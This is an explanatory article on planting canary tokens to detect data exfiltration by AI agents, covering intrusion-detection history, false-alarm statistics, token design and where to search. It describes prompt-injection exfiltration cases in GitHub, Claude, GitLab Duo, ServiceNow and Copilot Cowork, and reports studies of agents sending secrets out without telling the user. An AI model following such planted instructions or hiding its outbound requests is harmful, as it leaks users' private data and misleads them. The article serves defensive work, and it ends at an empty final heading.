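# Canary tokens in documents as detectors of data exfiltration by AI agents

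## What is a canary token, and how does an AI agent leak data?

A canary token is a unique string that someone plants in a document, file or prompt. If the string appears anywhere else, that shows the content around it has been copied or sent out. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground to warn them of gas. Security teams used these strings to detect human intruders long before language models existed. They now also plant them in the files, mailboxes and prompts that AI systems read, because many of those systems can also send text out.

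A company keeps forty supplier contracts in a folder. One of them, a genuine agreement with a haulage firm, has the reference HX-7Q2M-94TD-KW3P in its footer. A security officer generated that reference at random and recorded it only in her own register. An employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the folder, and the assistant opens all forty files and writes a two-page summary. Ten minutes later, the company's web proxy, the machine its outgoing traffic passes through, logs a request to a server that nobody in the company has heard of. The requested address contains HX-7Q2M-94TD-KW3P. A random string of that length could not have appeared there by coincidence, so text from the haulage contract has got into an outgoing request. The security officer cannot tell from the log entry whether anyone arranged this, who it was if so, or how much of the contract was sent along with the footer.

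Other fields use the word "canary" for different things. A stack canary is a value that a compiler places in memory beside a function's return address. If the value has changed when the function ends, something has overwritten that memory, and the program halts. Creators of AI benchmarks put a fixed string in their test files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on them. Researchers who study memorisation insert random sequences into training data and measure how readily the finished model reproduces them. The reference in the haulage contract marks text that a model reads while it works, and it works without a training run. *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, calls such markers "data leakage canaries".

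### What the agent has in front of it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as reading files, fetching web pages or sending mail. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) uses the term in much the same way. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and gives it arguments ("open this file", "fetch this address"). The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the context window, which is all the text the model receives as input for its next output. Once the assistant has read the contracts, its context window holds the employee's request, the footer with the canary, and anything else in the forty files.

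*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), a paper on agents that leak passwords and keys, describes an agent's context as the union of two sets, C = C_pub ∪ C_sec. C_sec holds the credentials that the agent needs for legitimate tool calls, while C_pub holds the task instructions and possibly untrusted content from outside. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of words in which it processes text), and, as Willison stresses, models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against its user's wishes. For example, a supplier who wanted his competitors' prices could hide such instructions in his own contract and wait for somebody to ask an agent to summarize it.

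Many agents run in a sandbox, a bounded environment which their data is not supposed to leave. Exfiltration is the movement of data to a place or party not authorised to have it, whether or not anyone intended it. The last part of that definition matters more than it may seem to. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes findings by the security firm Glow about coding agents. Reviewers wanted to see screenshots alongside proposed code changes, and the agents' command-line tool had no way to attach images in a private repository. So the agents put the images in public repositories and linked to them. In 93% of cases the repository belonged to the developer's own username and not to the company's account, which is hardly the first place a company would look. No attacker took part. (A screenshot also turns any string in it into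 pixels, and a plain text search will not find it there.)

### The ways out

An AI agent can leak text through any tool that reaches outside its sandbox. Each route puts the canary in a different place, so a defender who searches only one place will miss canaries that leaked by another route.

The simplest way for an agent to leak data is through an ordinary tool call. In May 2025 Willison described an attack by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner on agents connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. They filed a public issue (GitHub's name for a bug report or request) that contained instructions. The agent read the issue, looked through the user's private repositories, and opened a public pull request (a proposed change to code) that listed the repositories' names. A list of permitted destinations would not have stopped this leak, because it happened entirely on GitHub, where the user had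 sent the agent to work. Willison's collection also includes a January 2026 case involving Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could by default contact only a fixed list of domains. Anthropic's own domain was on the list, and researchers got the agent to upload files there, to an account that the attacker controlled.

An agent can also leak data by fetching a web page, because a web address can contain text and the server logs every address requested from it. The contracts leaked this way. Anthropic tried to prevent such leaks in its Claude chat product by refusing to fetch addresses that the model had composed itself. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in this defense. The tool would still follow links on pages it had already fetched, so a hostile site could offer enough links for the agent to spell out an answer letter by letter. Paul obtained the user's name,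 home city and employer, and Anthropic has since closed the gap. A canary leaked through such links would be spread over a series of requests, most of which would contain only part of it.

Images are a less obvious way to leak data. Many chat windows display an image by fetching it from whatever address the model's answer contains, so any private data in that address leaks as soon as the answer appears on the screen, without the click that a link needs. According to Willison's account, Omer Mayraz used an image against GitLab Duo, a coding assistant, and had the assistant rewrite private code in base64 (a standard way of writing any data as letters and digits) before putting it in the address. The user's browser or mail program requests the image outside the agent's sandbox, so a search of the sandbox's traffic would not find the request.

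Agents that can write messages can leak data by sending it in one. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes how Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni tested a set of cooperating agents in ServiceNow, a platform for business workflows. He added a line to a support ticket asking any AI agent that read it to email him data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read the ticket called on other agents with the necessary access, and they emailed him the data. ServiceNow said the system worked as designed, but it updated its documentation and warned its customers.

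The remaining route is in constant use. Most agents run on a model that another company hosts, and at each step the agent's software sends the context window to that company. The company therefore receives the haulage contract before the agent writes the first line of the summary. The customer has usually agreed to this, but the agreement may not cover everything the agent reads. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* relays a case from the security vendor NordLayer, which sells monitoring. A project's instructions pointed a coding assistant to one access token in a configuration file. The file also held production passwords and a token for the personnel system, and the assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. Prompts can also leak after they reach the provider. The industrial-security firm Dragos put canaries in two million prompts, and Moore (2026),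 in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the canaries exposed breaches at three providers.

### The Copilot Cowork leak

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a May 2026 demonstration in which security researchers combined several of these routes, without attacking real victims. Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 that acts with its user's permissions and can read nearly everything the user can.

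The attack began with a "skill", a file of instructions that teaches the agent a task and that users often find online and upload. The attacker had written five of this skill's 81 lines to steal data. When the user asked for a recap of the week's work, the agent opened the skill and followed all its instructions, including those five lines. It fetched pre-authenticated download links, which let anyone who has them download the user's files without logging in, and put them into image addresses in a Teams message to the user. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks permission before it sends such messages, but a message to the user's own account went out without approval. When the user opened the message, Teams loaded the images, which sent the links to the attacker's server.

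The attack worked in all of PromptArmor's trials, though there were only five. PromptArmor adds that the wording of the user's request made no difference as long as the agent invoked the skill. Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not prevent the leak. The agent searched more thoroughly and leaked every document from that week's Cowork sessions.

The requests carried links but none of the documents' text. If the haulage contract had been among the files, a search of outgoing traffic for the canary HX-7Q2M-94TD-KW3P would have found nothing. The attacker would then have downloaded the contract directly from Microsoft's servers, bypassing the company's proxy. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* also describes a separate flaw that let data out of the sandbox itself. Microsoft had mitigated that flaw by 19 August 2026.

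Willison's "lethal trifecta" explains why an agent like this is so exposed. It has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. Each of these abilities is fairly harmless alone and is a large part of why people want agents. Together they let a stranger plant instructions that make the agent send private data out. Willison does not trust filters advertised as catching 95% of injections, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He would rather remove one of the three abilities, and he thinks outside communication is generally the easiest to cut. Vendors mostly do this, closing one route at a time after each report. A canary token leaves the channel open and gives the defender a way to notice what goes through it. It may also help where the trifecta does not apply, as with the screenshots Glow found, which leaked without any hostile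 content.

### Decoys, marked documents and the trouble with reading

A canary token can be planted in a decoy document or a marked document. A decoy is a fake that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, such as a forty-first contract with a firm that does not exist. A marked document is a genuine one that people use, like the haulage contract. The choice affects how likely a thief is to take the document. In the Copilot Cowork demonstration, the agent targeted recently edited files, so it would probably have taken a marked contract that people were working on, but might well have missed a decoy that had sat untouched for a year.

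A canary can also raise an alarm in two ways. With string matching, the defender searches for the token at an observation point, a place where traffic or text passes by, such as the proxy in the contracts example. A callback is a signal that reaches the defender when somebody uses a planted link, hostname or credential. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes how he and a colleague left files with what look like real keys to Amazon's cloud service on machines they run to attract attackers. When a thief tries a key at Amazon, an alert goes off. Callbacks can work far beyond the defender's own network, which is where the Copilot Cowork files ended up, but a thief who takes the document without using the bait doesn't trigger an alert.

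Opening the decoy gives a human intruder away, but it is not a reliable sign of theft by an AI agent. An assistant told to summarise the folder will open all forty-one contracts, including the fake one, so an alarm triggered by opening would go off on every legitimate run. The transfer of the text to an AI company is also weak evidence of theft. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) cites telemetry from the firm Cyberhaven, covering seven million workers, in which 34.8% of the data that people submitted to AI tools was sensitive. The paper points out that ordinary work and deliberate theft now "share the same interface and transport path".

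The alarm therefore has to depend on where the string appears, and someone has to decide in advance which places are acceptable. The canary may properly appear in the agent's context window, in the request to a provider under contract, and even in the summary if the agent quotes the footer. It should not appear in a request to an unknown server. The defender also has to search in the right place. The text-level canary check in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* is a backstop for what the agent writes in its responses, and the paper leaves credentials in structured tool-call arguments out of scope. In the contracts example, the string left in the address the agent gave its fetching tool, so a check on the summary alone would have missed it.

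## What does the technique take from intrusion detection?

Marked documents come from espionage, where they were used to find out which of several trusted people had leaked a paper. Decoys come from computer security and were meant to detect intruders. Security teams came to like them because nobody has a good reason to touch a decoy, so an alarm is usually worth investigating. AI agents open nearly everything within reach, which weakens this argument much more for some kinds of decoy than for others.

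### The canary trap

In a canary trap, each recipient of a document gets a slightly different version. If the text turns up in a newspaper, the wording shows whose copy the newspaper had. British intelligence called the method the "barium meal test". The novelist Tom Clancy coined "canary trap" in *Patriot Games* (1987), where the hero writes six versions of each summary paragraph in a secret report and gives each of the 96 numbered copies its own combination. Four such paragraphs would allow 1,296 different copies. He makes the paragraphs lurid so that reporters will quote them word for word, since a paraphrase wouldn't identify the copy.

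In a canary trap, each recipient gets a differently worded copy as bait, and the publication of that wording serves as the alarm. The investigator learns which copy leaked, but not always who leaked it. In 2008, Elon Musk reportedly sent Tesla's employees individually worded emails to catch a leaker. The company's general counsel then forwarded his own version, which gave employees a copy they could leak without being identified by its wording.

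Every recipient of such a document is supposed to read it. The trap depends only on each version being unique and on a reliable record of who received which version.

### Stoll's bait files

Stoll (1988), in *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, describes how he and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory let an intruder keep using their computers for months so that they could trace him. The intruder used these machines to attack about 450 others, many of them military, and searched the ones he entered for words like "nuclear" and "sdi". The trace led to a German city, but his connections were too short for the telephone technicians to find the line.

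To give the intruder something to read, Stoll's group filled several files with invented memos, in heavy government jargon, about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile-defence programme. Only the files' owner and the system manager could read them, and an alarm went off when anyone did. The intruder, who had made himself system manager, found the files. He spent more than an hour on them, and the technicians completed the trace.

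The files also contained form letters offering more documents by mail from a fictitious secretary. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to her, asking to join the mailing list and requesting "classified information". Stoll concluded that the information had travelled from Germany to an American contact and that he was watching attempted espionage. The alarm on the files had shown only that someone was reading them, but the letter showed that their content had gone elsewhere, which makes it a callback in the modern sense.

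Stoll's group used string matching too. They set personal computers to watch the incoming lines for the names of accounts they knew the intruder had stolen.

### Honeypots and honeytokens

A honeypot is a computer, or part of one, that a defender sets up for intruders to attack. The practice is older than the general use of the term. In *An Evening with Berferd*, Cheswick recounts that on 7 January 1991 an intruder tried to get the password file from AT&T Bell Laboratories' internet gateway through a well-known hole in its mail program. Cheswick sent him a password file. He and his colleagues then kept the intruder busy for several months, partly in a closed-off area they called the "Jail", and watched what he did. Beyond detecting his presence, they inferred that he had a lot of time and a good list of security holes.

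In February 2003 Augusto Paes de Barros asked on a mailing list why the bait had to be a machine, when an account or a document would do. He proposed "honeytokens", information that should not be flowing over a network, so that finding it there means something is wrong. Lance Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, forwarded his message to a honeypot mailing list. Later that year Symantec (2003) published Spitzner's fuller account, which defines a honeytoken as a honeypot that is not a computer. It describes the idea as old, since map-makers are said to have drawn invented towns and roads to catch competitors who copied their maps.

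Spitzner's main example is a hospital that adds a fake record for a patient called John F. Kennedy. The hospital has hundreds of authorised users and thousands of records, so it is hard to work out who may see which. But nobody needs to see the Kennedy record, so an employee who opens it has most likely been looking through patients' records out of curiosity.

In another example, a shop hides a fake credit card number in its customer database and sets a network monitor to search for those sixteen digits. A thief who copies the whole database takes the fake number with the real ones, and the monitor detects it in the traffic. The haulage contract case was very similar. This method works only where the monitor can read the traffic, so for encrypted systems Spitzner suggests watching the files on the machine itself. He also borrows from the canary trap. A company can plant an email containing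 a fake login in each executive's mailbox, with a different password in each. If someone tries one of the passwords, the company can tell whose mail they have been reading.

Spitzner cautioned that someone has to investigate an alarm, because an employee who copies a fake research plan may be stealing it or may just be confused about where he should be looking.

In *Honeytokens and detection*, Herzog (2003) wanted to follow stolen records from the victim's network into others. He saw that this would require known tokens and cooperation between the networks. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* proposes that AI companies search uploads for their customers' canaries, but the companies would first need to agree to similar cooperation.

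### Files and passwords that raise the alarm

In *Honeyfiles*, Yuill, Zappe and colleagues (2004) built the alarm into a file server. Any user could turn any file into a honeyfile, and the server emailed that user when somebody opened it, giving the file's name and the network address of the computer that opened it. A file called passwords.txt would tempt an intruder browsing the server, while one with a dull name like sysrun1.dll would catch a thief who copied the entire directory. To keep owners from setting off their own alarms, Yuill and colleagues recommended names that look odd only to the owner, such as complete-passwords.txt for somebody who keeps no incomplete ones.

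An alarm meant that someone had got into the user's files, whatever method they had used, so honeyfiles could catch attacks that nobody had seen before. The evidence for them is thin, though. Yuill and colleagues tried the system on three students with security skills. Each student opened at least one honeyfile, but they found the files boring and did not search them thoroughly.

A honeyfile raises no further alarm once a thief has copied it to another computer. In 2009, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues tried to solve this in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* with documents that send a signal from wherever they are opened. Their Word decoys loaded a hidden image from a remote server, and their PDF decoys ran a short script. Both methods sent the server the machine's IP address and a token unique to the document. Each decoy also contained a hidden marker for network monitors to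 detect, and fake logins for email, university and bank accounts. A program regularly checked the Gmail accounts for visits from unfamiliar IP addresses, and raised the alarm if it could no longer log in, since a thief might have changed the password.

Bowen and colleagues put the decoys on honeypot machines and posted the machines' login details on web forums. Twenty people logged in during the first week, and five set off an alarm, all by using the logins planted in the decoys. These figures don't give a detection rate, because an unknown number of the twenty were merely curious and would never have tried a stolen password. The test also could not show whether the remote signals worked, since the machines had no software for opening the documents. When the researchers sent sample documents to ordinary users, the signals mostly worked on Windows, but the Word version failed in OpenOffice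 and Google Docs.

Honeywords, which Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed in 2013, put the bait in a password database. For each account, the system stores several false passwords alongside the real one, all as hashes (scrambled forms that are hard to reverse). A thief who steals the database and cracks the hashes cannot tell which password is real, and the server raises an alarm if he tries a false one. The account's owner has never seen the false passwords, so an attempt to use one is strong evidence that someone has stolen the database. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) credits Juels and Rivest with proving that a thief cannot identify the false passwords without triggering the alarm. That claim is a little too strong, because a thief who guesses blindly among nineteen false passwords and one real one still has a 5% chance of getting in unnoticed.

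Canarytokens, a service from the security company Thinkst, gives people who could not build this kind of bait themselves ready-made web addresses, documents and hostnames that trigger an alert when used. What the defender can infer from an alert depends on where the bait was planted. If an address appears in only one file, an alert from it means that something has read that file and followed the address.

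### Why operators wanted fewer alarms

With all of these devices except the canary trap, the object has no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious. Weinberg calls touching a decoy an "unambiguous policy violation", but that is too strong, because the person touching it could be a confused employee, as Spitzner points out. The inference still appealed to people who ran intrusion-detection systems, because most of the alarms from those systems could be false even when the systems were fairly accurate.

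Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits such a system. An operator who sees an alarm wants to know the probability that there has been an intrusion. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

P(I | A) = P(A | I) P(I) / [P(A | I) P(I) + P(A | not I) P(not I)]

Intrusions are rare, so P(I) is tiny and P(not I) is almost 1. Even a small false alarm rate, P(A | not I), can then produce more false alarms than true ones.

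UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides, supposes that 1% of traffic is hostile and that the system classifies both attacks and valid connections correctly 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 connections, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 990 of the 9,900 valid ones, so about 92% of the alarms are false. Catching all 100 attacks would hardly help, because the 990 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 0.1% would leave only about ten. But if only one connection in 10,000 were an attack, about 92% of the alarms would be false even at that lower rate. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version of his paper, warns that the necessary false alarm rate may sometimes be unattainable.

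A decoy has a false alarm rate close to zero because ordinary activity rarely touches it. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Spitzner compared 5,000 alerts a day from conventional detection with 5 or 10 from a honeypot in the same place. For similar reasons, Stoll preferred simple alarms on stolen account names to the expert systems that other researchers were building to spot abnormal behaviour. Technicians on two continents were waiting for his signal, sometimes at four in the morning, so he had to avoid false alarms.

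The calculation favours the decoy only if ordinary activity doesn't touch it. Yuill and colleagues warned that honeyfiles may fail in file spaces that people search regularly, or that many people share, because innocent searches would keep setting off the alarm.

### What changes when an agent does the reading

Both warnings apply to a folder that an AI agent reads for a whole department. Suppose agents go through the contracts folder 200 times a day, and one run a month is a theft. If opening the fake forty-first contract raises the alarm, the security officer gets about 4,400 alarms in 22 working days, and one of them is real.

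Yuill and colleagues would let certain processes and users, such as tape backups and the root user, who has full control of the machine, open honeyfiles without an alarm. Exempting the agent too would stop the false alarms, but it would also stop the real one, because a hijacked agent runs as the same process under the same account. An exemption for the root user would also have let Stoll's intruder open honeyfiles undetected. Watching only at quiet times doesn't help much either. Yuill and colleagues suggested that a user might set alarms on all his real files when he left work for the day, but this makes less sense if he has left an agent running overnight.

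The company could instead deny the agent permission to open the decoy. Any access would then be suspicious, as it was with Stoll's memos, but the alarm would only catch someone who had got round the permissions. The Copilot Cowork attack did not need to get round them, since the agent took files that its user was allowed to read. Bowen and colleagues distinguish masqueraders, who impersonate another user, from traitors, who use their own legitimate access. A hijacked agent is more like a traitor, and the researchers had no good way of testing their system on traitors.

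If the owner tells the agent which contract is fake, a thief who works through the agent may be able to learn whatever it knows, including which contract to avoid. Bowen and colleagues want the owner to recognise a decoy every time and the thief never to recognise it. But an agent that isn't told may mistake the fake contract for a real one, and would then put its prices in the summary.

Agents also make the remote signal less reliable. *Safeguarding LLMs* points out that callbacks fail when a service removes active content from the documents it receives, as AI services typically do. A thief's agent that reads only the plain text of a stolen decoy will therefore trigger nothing. False alarms can also occur, because an employee's agent may follow a planted link that looks relevant to its task, or a chat window may load a planted image automatically. The address of the requesting machine may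 not distinguish these from theft, since a request from an employee's agent will also seem to come from outside the company if the agent fetches pages through its provider's servers.

Text from a decoy document is still suspicious when it leaves the system, however many times agents have opened the file that day. A fake contract has no counterparty, and no auditor has asked for it, so there are very few innocent explanations if its reference appears in a request to an unknown server.

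More of the original argument holds for a decoy credential, because reading a password and using it are separate acts. An agent can read a fake password into its context window repeatedly without logging in anywhere, and no legitimate task requires that login. Honeywords are even less likely to cause false alarms, since the database holds only hashes and an agent that merely read it would have no password to try. A planted key in readable form carries more risk of a false alarm. Like Spitzner's confused employee, a coding agent whose own key has stopped working might try another that it finds in the project, setting off the alarm although nothing has left the sandbox. The company would want to know about this too, but it should not conclude from the login alone that someone has stolen the key.

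A marked document can work as a detector even if it has legitimate uses. The company itself sends the haulage contract, with the canary in the footer, to the haulage firm. As with the canary trap, the defender needs a unique string and a record of where it belongs. Agents make that record harder to keep, because each tool that the company gives an agent adds places where the text may properly go. Each place missing from the record will cause false alarms, and making the string longer would not prevent them because it is already unique.

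The canary trap also depends on the leaker keeping the original wording, which is the condition agents are most likely to break. Clancy's hero could tempt a reporter into quoting him, but an agent that summarises forty contracts in two pages rewrites almost everything and may well drop a reference number from a footer. If that summary leaks, it may include the haulage firm's prices without the canary.

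## How does a planted string show that text left the sandbox?

Sometimes the string survives and a search finds it. The security officer then has to trace it to one document and one run of the agent. She also has to decide what the match is evidence of, since the model may only have repeated a footer.

### Making the string and keeping the register

The officer generated the haulage reference at random. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* instead derives its tokens from a secret key. The organisation feeds the key and a file's identifier into HMAC-SHA256, a function whose output nobody can predict without the key, and keeps the first 16 bytes as a 128-bit token. The organisation can recompute the tokens if it loses its list, but so can a thief who steals the key and can guess the identifiers, which may just be file paths.

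Anyone searching for these tokens needs the list or the key. The paper's second scheme is for searchers who should have neither. The organisation signs a four-byte file identifier with a private key, and the searcher checks the signature with the matching public key. This increases the hidden data from 18 bytes to 70, which requires a longer document. Because the identifier is only four bytes, there is also about a 1% chance that two files among 10,000 share one, and a match on that identifier would not show which of the two had leaked.

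The register links each token to a document. The entry for HX-7Q2M-94TD-KW3P would give the contract's file name and version, its folder, the date the token was planted, and the places where the reference is allowed to appear. The officer should keep the register where the agent can't read it, because an agent that opened it would have every canary in its context window.

Registers can also fail without anyone noticing. *Canary tokens*, a documentation page for the security product grith, describes such a failure in version 0.3.1 of the product, which checks an agent's tool calls before they run. The command for adding a canary reports success but changes only its own temporary list, so the running monitor never receives the token. To register a canary permanently, the user has to edit a configuration file and restart the monitor. A company that trusted the success message would have planted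 a string that the monitor wasn't searching for. It could discover this by deliberately sending out a canary and checking whether the alarm goes off.

### The chance of a coincidence

If a token has b random bits, it equals any one unrelated string with probability 2^−b. For N tokens and M strings, the chance of at least one accidental match is therefore at most

P ≤ N × M / 2^b

If a billion random 128-bit tokens, far more than a company would plant, are compared with a trillion strings, the probability of any chance match is at most 10^9 × 10^12 / 2^128, or about 3 in 10^18. In running text, every position where a match could begin counts as a string, so a trillion strings is roughly a terabyte of text.

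The haulage reference is shorter. If the twelve characters after "HX" are random letters and digits, there are 36^12 possibilities, or about 62 bits. The chance that one such reference accidentally matches any of a trillion strings is about 1 in 5 million, which is low enough for one company. A billion references compared with the same trillion strings would produce around 200 accidental matches.

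Closed tests can use much shorter strings. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), Niu, Qu and colleagues planted canaries with six random characters, which allow about 2.2 billion endings. They call a collision between two of their 406 tasks "astronomically unlikely", which is too strong. If every task had one such canary, the chance that some pair shared an ending would be about 1 in 26,000. That is low enough for a benchmark, and the canaries also begin with the word CANARY, so ordinary text is unlikely to match them. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tests agents that operate a web browser, and some of its canaries are identifiers like EMP-2847, whose four digits allow only 10,000 values. This may do no harm on test websites whose contents the researchers control, but in a real company's traffic,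 a search for such a string would soon match a real employee number.

The formula also holds only if the defender generated the token at random and used it once. A user who copies the sample token from grith's documentation has the same canary as everyone else who copied it, and making the token longer would not help.

### Where to search

The defender can search at several observation points, and each has its own blind spots.

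| Observation point | What a search there can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | A canary in the agent's answer | Anything a tool sends while the answer looks harmless |
| Tool-call arguments | A canary in an address, command or message, before the tool runs | Tools and fields that the software does not log, and code that bypasses the tool interface |
| Network proxy | A canary in any request that passes through the proxy, whichever program made it | The contents of encrypted requests, unless the proxy decrypts them, and traffic on other paths |
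| DNS queries | A canary in a hostname, even if the request that follows fails | The rest of the address and the body of the request |
| Outside endpoint | Text that has arrived there | Text that went anywhere else |

Searching for the string only in the model's output is the weakest choice. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained instructions to send out a secret from its context window. The agent contacted the researchers' collecting server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in 95% of those runs its answer to the user gave no sign of this. The test used one small model, put the secret in plain view and gave the agent almost no safety instructions, so the 88% figure is a poor guide to other systems. The 95% figure probably applies better to other systems, because an agent has no particular reason to mention a request it made along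 the way.

Systems with several agents have more places to search for a planted string. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models, mostly from 2024, in 4,979 runs. When several agents worked together, private data appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of runs. It appeared in at least one of the final answer, messages between agents and shared memory in 68.9%. An audit of final answers alone would therefore miss about 60% of the runs that had a violation. The paper says such an audit misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the difference between the two percentages and so a share of all runs. Most of this data had not left the system, since a message from one agent to another can stay inside the same sandbox. The paper calls this exposure and counts it because the data may later end up in logs or be taken by intruders. The study also used other detectors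 alongside canary matching, so the percentages don't measure how well canaries work.

A search of tool-call arguments finds the canary before encryption hides it in network traffic. Coverage varies by product. According to its documentation, grith searches web addresses, shell commands and the names of files that the agent writes, but not the body of a request, so it would miss the haulage reference in an uploaded file. The search also misses code that makes no tool calls. Niu and colleagues tested attacks by add-ons that run as native code inside OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on its user's computer, and in a variant called NemoClaw. The attacks succeeded every time with all five models, because the add-on never had to go through the model.

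Improving one part of a system can also move the leak to another part. On SeClaw, a hardened variant of OpenClaw, the agent sends notifications through a tool with a fixed message field instead of as free text. Niu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had left credentials out of the free text, put them in the message field. A defender who searched only the free text would have missed this leak and seen an improvement.

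In the contracts example, the proxy logged the full address, so either the request was unencrypted or the company decrypts its outgoing traffic. If a proxy does not decrypt an encrypted request, it can usually record only the server's name. Decryption requires the company to install its own certificate on every machine, and some programs reject that certificate.

Text can also leave the sandbox through DNS, the system that translates hostnames into numeric addresses. Before a program connects to a server, it sends a query containing the server's hostname, and this query may get out even if a firewall then blocks the connection. Hostnames are not case-sensitive, so the search for the planted string must ignore case too. Lan and colleagues did not test this route.

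### From a match to one session

The defender also has to decide what counts as a match. A plain search for the haulage reference would miss a copy with a line break in the middle. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), a study of planted secrets, states its matching rule exactly. The program deletes everything except letters and digits, searches for the whole 16-character secret, then decodes suitable pieces of text from base64 once and searches again. Detecting text that an agent has rewritten requires other methods, but a published rule lets readers know what the count leaves out.

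Once there is a match, the officer can use the register to identify the contract but not the run, because agents may open the folder 200 times a day and every run reads the same footer. To find the run, she has to compare the time and account in the proxy log with the agents' own records. If several runs were using the same account then, she may not be able to tell them apart.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reverse problem, in which a stranger's agent is causing trouble and the victim wants to know whose it is. An authorised investigator puts a new string, such as a made-up returns number, where the agent will read it, and notes the time. The company that hosts the model then searches only a narrow window of its logs around that time, to keep the search small. The string distinguishes the agent's session from others active in that window, which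 lets the company identify the account.

A company could adapt this for its own agents. If the software that opens the haulage contract inserted a different reference on each run, the string in a leaked request would identify both the file and the run. The register would need an entry for every reading, showing which version the agent received.

### What a match is evidence of

If the haulage reference turns up in the two-page summary, this shows that the model repeated it, but nothing has necessarily left the sandbox. The employee may even have wanted the reference included. The agent may also have saved the string in its memory earlier, rather than reading it from a file in this run. *Checking Leakage Witnesses* trained the secrets into the model beforehand, so the model could produce them without reading a document. An answer can still cause a leak afterwards if the chat window loads an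 image from an address in the answer, as happened with GitLab Duo.

If the reference appears in the address that the agent gives its fetching tool, the agent has tried to send it out, but the attempt may fail. In one of Lan and colleagues' tests, the agent tried to contact the attacker's server in all 30 runs, and a list of permitted domains stopped it every time. According to grith, a canary in an outbound call "is proof that something is exfiltrating". But grith blocks the call, so if it works as designed, that call carries nothing out. The company's proxy log could provide stronger evidence than the tool call if it recorded a reply from the unknown server, because the request would then almost certainly have arrived.

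Finding the string outside the sandbox shows that the text has left it. *CARI* (2026), a test of coding agents, applies this standard to stolen credentials. An attack succeeds only if the exact canary reaches a designated endpoint; printing the command or describing the theft does not count. Testers can check this because they run the endpoint. The security officer doesn't run the unknown server, so she would probably have to wait for the text to surface somewhere, for example on a forum.

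Even then, the haulage firm has the same contract with the same footer, so the text might have left through the firm's office, with no agent involved. She could have ruled this out by putting different references in the folder's copy and the copy she sent to the firm, as in a canary trap.

Suppose the contract also contains a login for a freight-tracking website that the officer has set up as bait, and the website records an attempt to use it. Someone or something has acted on the text, and it may well have been a program. In Help Net Security's *Product showcase*, the security company GitGuardian describes malware that tests stolen credentials within seconds. GitGuardian says that the use of its decoy keys "is the intrusion", but the login attempt may have come from inside the sandbox, as with the coding agent that tries a stray key. The attempt alone therefore doesn't show that the text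 left the sandbox.

The address the login came from may help, but not always, because when bait sits behind a service such as Cloudflare, the alert can show Cloudflare's address instead of the visitor's, as Zeltser explains in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*. An unused login raises no alert, and GitGuardian writes that deception "detects use, not theft".

### Ordinary false positives

Lan and colleagues also ran their agent 120 times on harmless pages. It never contacted the attacker's server, so they report a false positive rate of zero. But the harmless pages gave the agent no reason to contact that server, so these runs had hardly any opportunity to cause a false alarm, while a company's ordinary traffic has many.

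Many chat programs fetch any posted link to show a preview. If the link is a planted callback, the preview triggers it before anyone clicks. Zeltser considers planted web addresses the noisiest kind of bait because people click on them, and document indexers and automated build and test systems fetch any address they find. The alert usually includes the time, the source address and the requesting program's self-reported name, which may be enough to recognise the company's own indexer.

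Logging can also trigger an alarm when the agent hasn't sent the string anywhere. Niu and colleagues found that OpenClaw hides credentials on the screen but writes every tool call, with its full arguments, to a log file. Many companies send their logs to an outside monitoring service, and the proxy would then detect the haulage reference in that traffic. This is a false positive if the service is allowed to hold contract text, and a real but unintended exfiltration if it isn't.

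The defender's own security tools can set off the alarm too. A mail scanner may open planted links to check them for malware, and a program that looks for exposed passwords may try a decoy key to see whether it still works. An alert email that quotes the canary can trigger another alert when it passes through the proxy. The officer can avoid that loop by putting the canary's register entry number in the alert instead of the string.

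Blocking rules can also stop work that stays inside the sandbox. Since grith searches shell commands, it would presumably block an agent that was only searching its own folder for the haulage reference. The design in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* avoids some of these problems by keeping the tools' real credentials in a separate store and putting canaries only in the text that the model reads, so no legitimate tool call needs to contain a canary. A marked document can't be protected this way because it has legitimate uses.

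### Alerting and blocking

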